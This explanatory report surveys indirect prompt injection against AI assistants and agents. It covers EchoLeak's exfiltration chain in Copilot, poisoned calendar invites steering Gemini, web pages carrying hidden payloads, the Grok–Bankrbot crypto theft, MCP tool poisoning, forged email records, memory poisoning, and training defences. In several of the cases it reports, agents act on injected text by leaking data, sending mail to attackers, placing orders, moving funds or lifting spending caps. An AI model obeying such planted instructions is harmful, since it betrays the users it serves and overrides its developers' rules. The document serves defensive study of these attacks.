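An attacker who writes to an inbox chooses the victim, and needs no access to the organisation's files. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and Teams chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The discoverers' own account, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the sequence:

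1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's classifier inspects the text for prompt injection, but the instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient, and the classifier lets them through.
2. The email waits until the employee asks Copilot a question. The researchers had written one long message with sections on many workplace subjects, so that a search for any of them might select it.
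3. Copilot puts the email in the context beside the employee's own material. Following the email, the model picks out the most sensitive information there and writes it into a web address, which it presents as the location of an image.
4. Copilot removes outside links from its answers, but the filter misses a less common way of writing one.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It may fetch images only from an approved list of sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list will contact an outside address on the browser's behalf. That request delivers the data to the attacker's server.

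Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. She only had to use Copilot as she normally would. Copilot's answer contained no warning, and the attacker could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source.

The software that displayed the model's answer made the request that sent the data out. The model changed only its answer and called no tool to send the data, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would have found nothing to refuse. If an assistant's answers can contain images or links, complete mediation has to cover the display as well.

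The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary code, and they also failed, but engineers can close such gaps once they know about them.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, was real, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. But the article reports no evidence of malicious use, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

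Nassi and colleagues used a calendar invitation to reach parts of a person's life beyond her documents. They attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using their own accounts. They put the injected text in the title of an invitation or the subject line of an email, and they list shared documents as another route. The attacker needed the victim's email address, and an invitation worked only if her calendar settings accepted it. The attack began when she asked the assistant an everyday question, such as what events she had coming up.

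Gemini's design already included some separation. A central model planned the work and passed parts of it to specialised agents for mail, the calendar or devices in the home. Only the central model could start another agent, and each agent's context was isolated. But the calendar agent had to return event titles, which carried the injected text into the central model's context. That text could then trigger agents unrelated to the calendar. In several demonstrations, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video only after the user had seen an ordinary list of events and thanked the assistant. Other invitations made Gemini delete an event or send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

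The paper lists 14 scenarios and describes new experiments for 11. It argues by extension from the others that phishing and a self-spreading worm are possible. For disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, it relies on an earlier demonstration. Its headline figure of 73 per cent is the share of threats that the researchers rated as high to critical risk, though their list gives 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The rating combines the possible damage with a score for how little equipment, skill and preparation an attacker would need. Neither the 73 per cent figure nor the demonstrations measure how often such an invitation would work.

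The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injections. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. In April 2026, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on".

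Even a user who reads her email carefully may not see everything the model reads. Emails often use HTML, the markup language of web pages, which lets a sender include text that the mail program does not display. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test in which such text steered a summariser. The researchers deliberately left that system without guards, so the test is weak evidence about products that have them.

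### Web pages

Someone who plants text in a web page to steer a model usually has no particular victim in mind and waits for an agent to read it. Researchers can look for planted text on the public web, but not in private mailboxes.

In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The team searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles explaining prompt injection contain the same phrases. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and requests that AI systems leave the site alone. Some were meant only to add useful context to summaries of the page. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several would have deleted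 the files on the reader's machine.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more cases in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise might be a handful of pages or thousands. Most of the authors seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few used the more advanced methods researchers had published. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, where Google says people have also found injections.

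Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which the security company Forcepoint published on 22 April, describes ten live sites. One page had instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another had instructions to obtain an API key (a credential that lets software use an online service), and a third had a command to delete files. Most of the instructions were hidden in comments in the page's code, in metadata or in invisible lettering, but the deletion command was in plain view. Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions in the PayPal case as signs of an attack ready for use. They may be, but a prankster could easily have included the same detail. Two of the other pages had requests for a poem about corn and for repeated mentions of cows.

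Sewani's ten examples support only the claim that people have published instructions that would do harm if an agent obeyed them. He concludes that in every case a real-world action follows once an agent reads the page, but he names no agent that obeyed and no one who lost money. He also thinks that wording shared between sites suggests organised tools, though Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

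In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for nearly 4,000 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two further sources, which scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to about 15,400.

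The site's own operator wrote 81 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18 per cent were in material such as job postings on someone else's platform, and 2 per cent were in visitors' comments. Many of the injections served to detect or repel bots. The most common template was a request for random numbers. About 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and some 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Only 54 templates covered 95 per cent of cases, which could reflect shared tools, as Sewani suspects, or simple copying.

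About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, so a person who checked the page before sending an agent to it would have missed those unless they read the source code.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the injections' effects in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages. Compliance was highest, at 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structural markup. Converting the page to plain text had removed signs that a passage came from a comment or a hidden element, so the developer's choice of format affected the result. These rates are for templates already on the web and for models that only wrote summaries. An attacker who prepared a page for one particular agent might succeed much more often.

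### Confirmed losses

Attackers in reports since the spring seem more interested in money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Both articles describe attempts, but attackers did steal money in an incident involving Grok, the chatbot on X, and Bankrbot, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions.

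Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, published on 6 May 2026, the attacker asked Grok to decode some Morse code and pass the result to Bankrbot. The decoded text was an order to transfer three billion tokens, worth about $200,000, and Bankrbot carried it out.

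The attacker was a legitimate user of Grok, and translating a message is an ordinary request, but he had no authority over the wallet. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner, even though any stranger on X could influence what Grok wrote. The wallet also held a membership token that allowed larger transfers. Attack of the Fanboy reports that the attacker had sent the token there himself, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that he found it already there.

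The Insider adds that Bankr had once blocked its agent from processing Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but had not carried the block over to the latest version. Bankr restored it after the theft. A developer there said that 80 per cent of the money had come back.

Two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) puts the losses at $170,000 or more, which Bankr promised to reimburse. The cause is less certain. Yu Xian of the security firm SlowMist blamed the link between Grok and Bankrbot, but his post cites a reply from Bankrbot itself, and a chatbot is an unreliable source on how its own system failed. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) notes that one victim saw no sign of anyone else logging in, which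 suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr also told users to check their devices for malware.

These losses come from a small part of finance, where software can move money at once and the transfers are public. Thefts of private data are much easier to miss, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Tests suggest that the opportunity for theft is wider than the confirmed cases show. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports an experiment at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps, though nothing was stolen.

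### Steering without a command

An attacker can sometimes steer a model without giving it an instruction. Suppose someone who appears to be the user's regular supplier emails to say that the firm has changed banks and gives a new account number, but doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. When the user later asks for a draft of this month's payment, the assistant fills in the new number because she would want current details. If the sender lied, he has changed the account number in a payment she requested. A legitimate email from a colleague moving a meeting to four o'clock influences the assistant in the same way.

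Chang and colleagues planted one document containing false information for each question in a collection of general-knowledge questions. They added two tokens to the start of each document so that the retrieval system would select it. Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, gave the false answer in 58 per cent of cases. An older method, which put the whole question at the start of the document, worked equally well. A larger model with better sources might resist more of these falsehoods, but to do so it would have to judge which source to believe.

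Carefully chosen true statements can mislead in the same way. A hotel could publish several pages that mention only its good reviews. If a search returns five passages and the hotel wrote three of them, the model may accurately summarise all five in a fluent answer with real sources and still give the traveller a distorted picture.

Both tactics could still steer a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. Such a model would score 100 per cent on the test by Zverev and colleagues, because it would carry out no task in its data. A detector such as AEGIS, which looks for commands among factual content, would find none. The web surveys by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues were searches for the wording of commands, so their counts leave out any page that steers a model with false or one-sided facts alone.

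## How do tool descriptions and tool results steer a model?

The inbox assistant can reach emails and web pages only through tools, and each tool adds text to the context. A tool's description arrives before the assistant starts work, and its results arrive during the work. The results mix facts recorded by the mail service, such as a sender's address, with whatever the sender typed.

### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

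Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that the context at the start of a task contains only the system prompt, which typically includes the tool descriptions. The agent loop then adds the user's request and the result of each tool call, and ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another call.

To summarise three unread emails, the assistant might call a tool four times, once to list the messages and once to open each of them. The tool descriptions stay in the context throughout.

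The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common standard for connecting tools from different suppliers. A supplier runs a server that offers one or more tools, and the assistant's software, the client, connects to it. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the client requests a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server and passes the result back to the model. ChatGPT and Claude offer outside services through directories of "connectors", which held 1,933 and 535 connectors respectively at the end of June 2026, according to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*.

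The model needs tool descriptions to choose a tool, so the client usually loads all of them, including those for tools the model will never use. They often sit beside the developer's rules. Through attention, the descriptions can influence every token the model writes afterwards, whichever tool it is calling. An early position may make a malicious description more effective, since the role probes of Ye and colleagues classed text near the start of the context as system text in one model.

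### A poisoned tool that nobody calls

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers connected a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and a file of credentials, and to pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. The agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full argument.

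The second experiment is closer to the inbox example. The researchers connected a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered only the adding tool. The adding tool's description falsely claimed that the email tool had to send messages to a particular address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead, without ever calling the adding tool.

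The adding tool had no permission to send email and did not need any, because the agent used the trusted email tool's permission on behalf of a supplier who lacked it. This is another case of the confused deputy. A monitor that checked only whether the agent may use the email tool would have allowed the call. To stop it, the monitor would also have needed a rule about recipients.

Invariant Labs, which builds security tools for agents, calls this kind of attack tool poisoning. Its two experiments show that the attack can work, but not how often. To measure its success rate, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 353 genuine tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases for *MCPTox*. Each case paired an ordinary request with one extra tool whose description contained a malicious instruction. The researchers placed this description in the system prompt with those of the genuine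 tools, then recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments. The success rate was the number of cases in which the model used a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action, divided by the number of valid outputs.

Across 20 model settings the average success rate was 36.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 reached 70.9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average at 34.3 per cent. The lowest rate was 5.1 per cent, for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned off.

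The most successful type of attack kept the action the user chose but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time on average. Russinovich's probes also did poorly on this type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3 per cent of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the malicious instruction. In another 18.9 per cent of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success because it would be easier to notice, so their success rates understate how often a description influenced the model.

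Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is the effect of reasoning. Turning it on raised the rate from 14.0 to 41.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B, and by 22 to 35 percentage points for the three larger Qwen3 models. The effect of size was less consistent. Qwen3-14B was less vulnerable than Qwen3-8B, and the 235-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter one, whether reasoning was on or off.

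The wording of an attack has to suit its place in the context. When the researchers moved malicious commands written for tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8B with reasoning fell to 0.1 per cent. They suggest this is because a tool result is the most recent text when the model decides what to do, whereas a description is one of many it read earlier, and a bare command there isn't linked to any later event. A model's resistance to malicious emails in tool results is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle malicious tool descriptions.

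All the models in *MCPTox* date from before the autumn of 2025, so the rates are not estimates for current products. The researchers also inserted the poisoned descriptions themselves, whereas a real attacker must first get someone to connect his tool or gain control of one that people already use.

### Why one approval is not enough

A user who reads every description before connecting a tool approves only the text she read, and the supplier can replace that text later. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server's set of tools to change. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, a server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one when its list changes, and in technical standards "should" is weaker than "must". The notice goes to the client, which may load the new descriptions without showing them to the user.

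Invariant Labs calls this kind of malicious change a rug pull. In Willison's example, a tool looks safe on the day a user approves it, but within a week it is sending her credentials to an attacker.

Harmless changes are very common. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live on Claude and ChatGPT, and found changes in 931 of them, or 37 per cent. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and added 1,686 tools to existing connectors. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete data. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors such changes. Its headline figure of one change every nine minutes covers all the connectors together, so any one user would see changes less often. That rate gives about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or fewer than three per connector on average.

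In the same period, 283 connectors began to add general instructions to the model's context, mostly after ChatGPT introduced a field for them. One supplier, Aleph, used the field to have agents submit feedback whenever its tools gave a poor result. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive material from the user's work. Aleph presumably wanted to improve its product, but the user had not asked for the feedback, and Aleph had no authority over her task.

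The 2025 specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But a user who approves a server has decided to trust it, so the rule does not protect her if the server's owner later changes or an attacker takes it over.

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which ordinary code can enforce. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its description, a short string that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the text. The client computes the hash again before each use and refuses the tool if the hash has changed. This stops silent changes to the description, but the user has to review even harmless rewrites. Pinning doesn't establish whether the original text was safe, and it doesn't constrain the supplier's server, which can return anything when the agent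 calls the tool.

### How a tool result can contain a forged email

Even an honest tool returns a mixture of trusted and untrusted data. Choi and colleagues divide the context into instructions *I* and agent data *D*, and split *D* into trusted data *D*<sub>T</sub> and untrusted data *D*<sub>U</sub>. Trusted data is what the tool or the agent's software generates by its own logic, such as an email's identifier, the sender's address or the record of which tools have run. Untrusted data is what an outsider can set, such as the email's subject line and body. They assume that the mail service is honest and reports the sender correctly.

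Let *D*<sub>A</sub> be the attacker's text, and let the symbol ‖ mean that one piece of text is embedded in another. Choi and colleagues write the familiar kind of attack, which they call instruction injection, as

LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈<sub>II</sub> LLM(*I* ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>))

The left side of the formula has the attacker's text in the untrusted data, and the right side has it in the instructions. Under the formula, the model's output is almost the same in both cases. This is how an email containing an order to forward a document succeeds.

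In agent data injection, the attacker's text starts in the same place but has a different effect:

LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈<sub>ADI</sub> LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>))

The model now treats the attacker's text as part of the trusted data. It continues with the user's task but relies on a fact that the attacker forged. A model could separate instructions from data perfectly and still make this mistake, because it correctly treats the text as data but wrongly trusts it.

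Suppose the mail tool returns messages in JSON, a common format that puts names and values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. These punctuation marks are delimiters, which show where one item ends and the next begins. An attacker writes an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with Alice as the sender of the second:

| | What a parser finds | What the model may find |
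|---|---|---|
| First email | Sent by the attacker, with one long body | Sent by the attacker, with a short body |
| Second email | None | Sent by Alice, with text the attacker chose |

If the user has told her assistant to act only on requests from Alice, the assistant may now act on the attacker's request as if it came from Alice. A false claim in an ordinary email is less likely to mislead the model, because the model's input still shows who made the claim.

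Role tags don't help here because the whole list of emails is one tool result with one tag. Only ordinary punctuation separates Alice's address from a stranger's prose.

### Exact and approximate delimiters

A parser would read the body of the forged email as text, because the tool puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the body when it converts the email to JSON. This is called escaping, and it tells the parser that the mark is part of the text. An SQL injection attack depends on exactly the right character in a form the parser accepts, so a programmer can stop it by escaping or removing that character.

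A language model has no such rule. The backslash is only one piece of evidence about the structure of the text, and the model may still treat what follows as a new record. The attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 41.8 per cent of attempts with escaped quotation marks, 43.3 per cent with curly quotation marks, and 38.8 per cent with dollar signs in place of quotation marks. A parser would reject all of these as delimiters. Choi and colleagues therefore call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection.

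A forgery succeeds more often when it is complete. Across six models, a fake record with all the expected fields succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 11.8 to 20.0 per cent for stray fields that did not form a valid record. Exact delimiters also helped the attacker on web pages, where agents do not escape them. They worked every time on GPT-5.2, while approximate versions worked in 20.0 to 53.3 per cent of attempts.

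The researchers tested the models with 112 JSON cases, drawn from sources such as emails, calendars and shared files, and 45 cases in the format that a web agent uses to list the parts of a page. The model had to answer a simple question, such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contained. These are the shares of attacks in which the model returned the forged data, with no extra defence:

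| Model | JSON | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

One remedy is to make the format unpredictable. The researchers added six random characters to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. This cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3.0 per cent or less. It was less effective when an agent had to process a whole list. For example, an attacker could add a fake payment to a list of transactions, and the agent would include it in the total despite the wrong ending.

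### Agents, products and vendors

Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With no added defence, 935 existing instruction-injection attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and 108 new data-injection attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time. With various defences, instruction injection succeeded between 0.0 and 0.7 per cent of the time, and data injection up to 50.0 per cent.

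That maximum came with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that looks for injected commands. It detected none of the 108 attacks, which contained no commands of the usual kind. A second guard model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request and approved 94 of the 108. The actions did match the request, but the facts behind them were false. One configuration, which uses ordinary code to track where data came from, stopped all 108 attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5 to 36.5 per cent.

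The contrast between the two kinds of attack is probably due partly to their age. The instruction-injection attacks came with a benchmark published in 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for them, whereas the data-injection attacks were new. The near-zero rates apply to known commands and may not hold for commands written to defeat GPT-5.2.

The researchers also attacked real products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser number the buttons on a web page so the model can refer to them. The researchers posted a product review that imitated a "Read More" button and reused the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent summarising reviews tried to click "Read More" but clicked "Buy Now" instead, which placed an order. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which labels buttons with random identifiers. In three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI,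 a forged tool result led the model to proceed as if it had already inspected a code change, and it moved to merge the real, malicious change. Claude in Chrome and the coding agents asked for approval first, but their prompts did little to help the user spot the deception.

ChatGPT and Claude also named the wrong sender when the user asked who had written an email. This attack requires knowing how the product formats emails for the model. If the software runs on the attacker's own machine, he can read the code or watch the output. A cloud service's format is hidden, so the researchers extracted it by jailbreaking the model, which does not always work.

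OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out in July 2026. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

### How a poisoned result survives in memory

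Closing a conversation removes a malicious email from the context, unless the agent has saved something from the email. Many personal agents keep notes between sessions, which helps users. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an email assistant that remembers a changed deadline and uses it to draft a later message. Depending on its design, such an assistant may store a summary, extracted facts or the original wording.

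According to *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), personal agents of this kind write their own memory, and the software includes it in the system prompt. A stranger's claim can therefore enter the context as a tool result on Monday and return on Tuesday alongside the developer's instructions, without the role tag that marked it as outside text. A model trained to prioritize the system prompt would then have more reason to rely on the claim.

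Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence with a real mail server in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They placed one malicious email among harmless ones and had an agent process the inbox. They then opened a new session and asked a question to which the false memory was relevant. The false memories included facts and supposed user preferences. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later acted on it.

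OpenClaw, a personal agent, failed in this way in 87.5 per cent of 56 test cases when it ran on GPT-5.4. An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 71.4 per cent. Each attack was a single email, and the attacker received no feedback from the agent. However, the emails were written by a specialised model that the researchers had trained against a local imitation of such agents. The rates therefore apply to a well-prepared attacker and don't measure how often a casual attempt would work.

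The stored text need not contain an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday she asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. The agent plans the payment she wants but sends the money to the attacker's account. Unless the software has stored the number's origin with it, a check on Tuesday's payment cannot detect that the number came from an untrusted document.

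### How it spreads between agents

Developers sometimes divide a task among several agents so that the one making the plan does not read untrusted text directly. Choi and colleagues tested one such system, IsolateGPT, in which a planner works out the steps and executor agents call the tools and report back. Data injection still succeeded in 40.7 per cent of the 108 attacks, a modest improvement on 49.1 per cent for the single agent. The attacks could succeed without changing the plan because an executor misread the forged record and returned a false value, which the system used in a later step.

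The executor's report may make the forgery harder to find. The original email contains odd punctuation that a person or a program could notice, but a fooled executor may report only that the message came from Alice. Similarly, Bankrbot received a transfer order in a reply from Grok, and nothing in the reply showed that a stranger had supplied the order.

A user may be using several models without having set up a team of agents. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call another AI service. If the inbox assistant uses one of them to search a company's documents, the tool result may be a second model's summary of text that the assistant never receives.

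## Can a model be trained to rank its sources?

The software that assembles the inbox assistant's context knows which passages came from a tool because it fetched them. The model receives only the tokens, and a passage's style can affect its response more than the role tag does. Since 2024, researchers have tried four ways to make models give more weight to a passage's source: marking untrusted text, training models on a ranking of roles, training them on examples of injections handled well and badly, and giving data its own embeddings.

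### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes only the prompt. The software alters the untrusted text to show its origin, and the system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. The simplest version puts delimiters around an email. Another replaces the spaces between words with an unusual character, so the mark recurs throughout. A third encodes the whole email in a scheme such as Base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

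A mark at every word is harder to miss than a role tag at the start of a long tool result. But a sentence in the system prompt has to explain the mark, so spotlighting works only if the model follows that sentence and not the email. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested spotlighting in AgentDojo's simulated tasks on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Averaged over five kinds of fixed attack, the attacker succeeded in 33.3 per cent of attacked tasks with no defence and in 29.1 per cent with spotlighting. Sandwiching, which places trusted reminders around the untrusted text, lowered the figure to 17.1 per cent. Larger models may make better use of the marks.

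### A ranking of roles

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank tool results. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, turn the ranking into a rule. The instructions of the *i*-th role define a set *C*<sub>i</sub> of acceptable responses. Starting from the set *B*<sub>0</sub> of all possible responses, the rule works down the ranking:

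*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if the two sets overlap, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> if they do not

Suppose the developer of the inbox assistant forbids sending mail unless the user asks for it, and the user asks only for a summary. One of the emails contains an order to forward her tax documents. No response can follow both that order and the developer's rule, so a model that ranks the developer above the email should ignore the order.

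This settles conflicts, but an injected instruction need not conflict with anything. An email might ask that any summary of the inbox describe the email's sender as reliable. Neither the developer nor the user has ruled that out, so the request stands under the formula as written, although the sender had no authority to make it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test from the security company HiddenLayer, uses a stricter definition, under which tool results supply information for the user's task but are "not independently authorized to issue new instructions".

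To get the model to apply whichever definition they choose, developers train it on conversations with conflicting instructions and reward the responses that follow the ranking.

### Training on good and bad responses

StruQ, also from 2024, is modelled on the parameterised query. The developer puts the instruction and the data in separate fields marked by reserved delimiters, and the software strips those delimiters from the data. The developer trains the model on examples in which the data field contains an injected instruction and the target response answers only the instruction field. Both fields still enter the model as one sequence, so the separation depends on what the model has learned.

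SecAlign, from later that year, adds a bad response to each example. A training example for the inbox assistant might look like this:

| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Summarise my unread email |
| Data | A landlord's message about a plumber's visit on Thursday, with an added request to forward the user's tax documents |
| Preferred response | A summary that mentions the visit and reports that the message asks for tax documents |
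| Rejected response | A call to the mail tool that forwards the documents |

SecAlign trains on such pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( π(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>+</sup>|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) / π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sup>−</sup>|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the input, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred response and *y*<sup>−</sup> the rejected one. The model in training gives a response the probability π, and a frozen copy from before training gives it π<sub>0</sub>. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The two models start out identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the summary and divides that of the forwarding call by 100, the loss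 with *β* = 0.1 falls to about 0.46.

The loss therefore rewards a wider gap between two specific responses to one input. It has no term for who wrote the request. The landlord example is equally consistent with the lessons "don't obey requests in data", "ignore whatever comes last" and "never forward tax documents". Which lesson the model learns depends on the other examples.

### Separate embeddings for data

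A model normally looks up the same vector for "send" whether the word comes from the user or from an email. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to learn an extra vector for each role and add it to the vector of every token with that role. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees instead:

instruction token: *x* = *e*(token)  data token: *x* = *R* *e*(token)

In these formulas, *e* is the ordinary lookup and *R* is the fixed rotation. A rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so words in an email keep their relations to one another, but each has a different vector from the same word in an instruction. The developer then trains the model further to use this difference.

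Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to enforcement. The software selects which tokens to rotate, and no wording in an email can undo the rotation. But the guarantee covers only the input to the first layer. After that, attention mixes the vectors, and learned weights determine whether an instruction in rotated text leads to a tool call.

### Training against an attacker

StruQ and SecAlign built their training attacks from a fixed set of templates, so other kinds of attack could get past them. He and colleagues tried having an existing attacker model write new attacks during training, but it kept returning to two templates that worked. The success rate of one family of attacks that the defended model had not been trained on rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

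Guo and colleagues guard against such narrowness by varying the tasks and by making the attacker respond to the model as it improves. Their training loop has three steps:

1. Each task starts with a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacker model writes a lower-ranking message meant to cause a violation, tries it on the model in training, sees the result and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries.
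3. The model in training answers the final message several times, and the training makes answers that pass the check more likely.

The check is ordinary code, so the model can't earn a reward by persuading a judge. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, in this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, which includes attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, the score rose from 44 to 100 per cent. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88 to 91 per cent. The internal set is fixed, so a perfect score on it is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks that someone writes after seeing the trained model.

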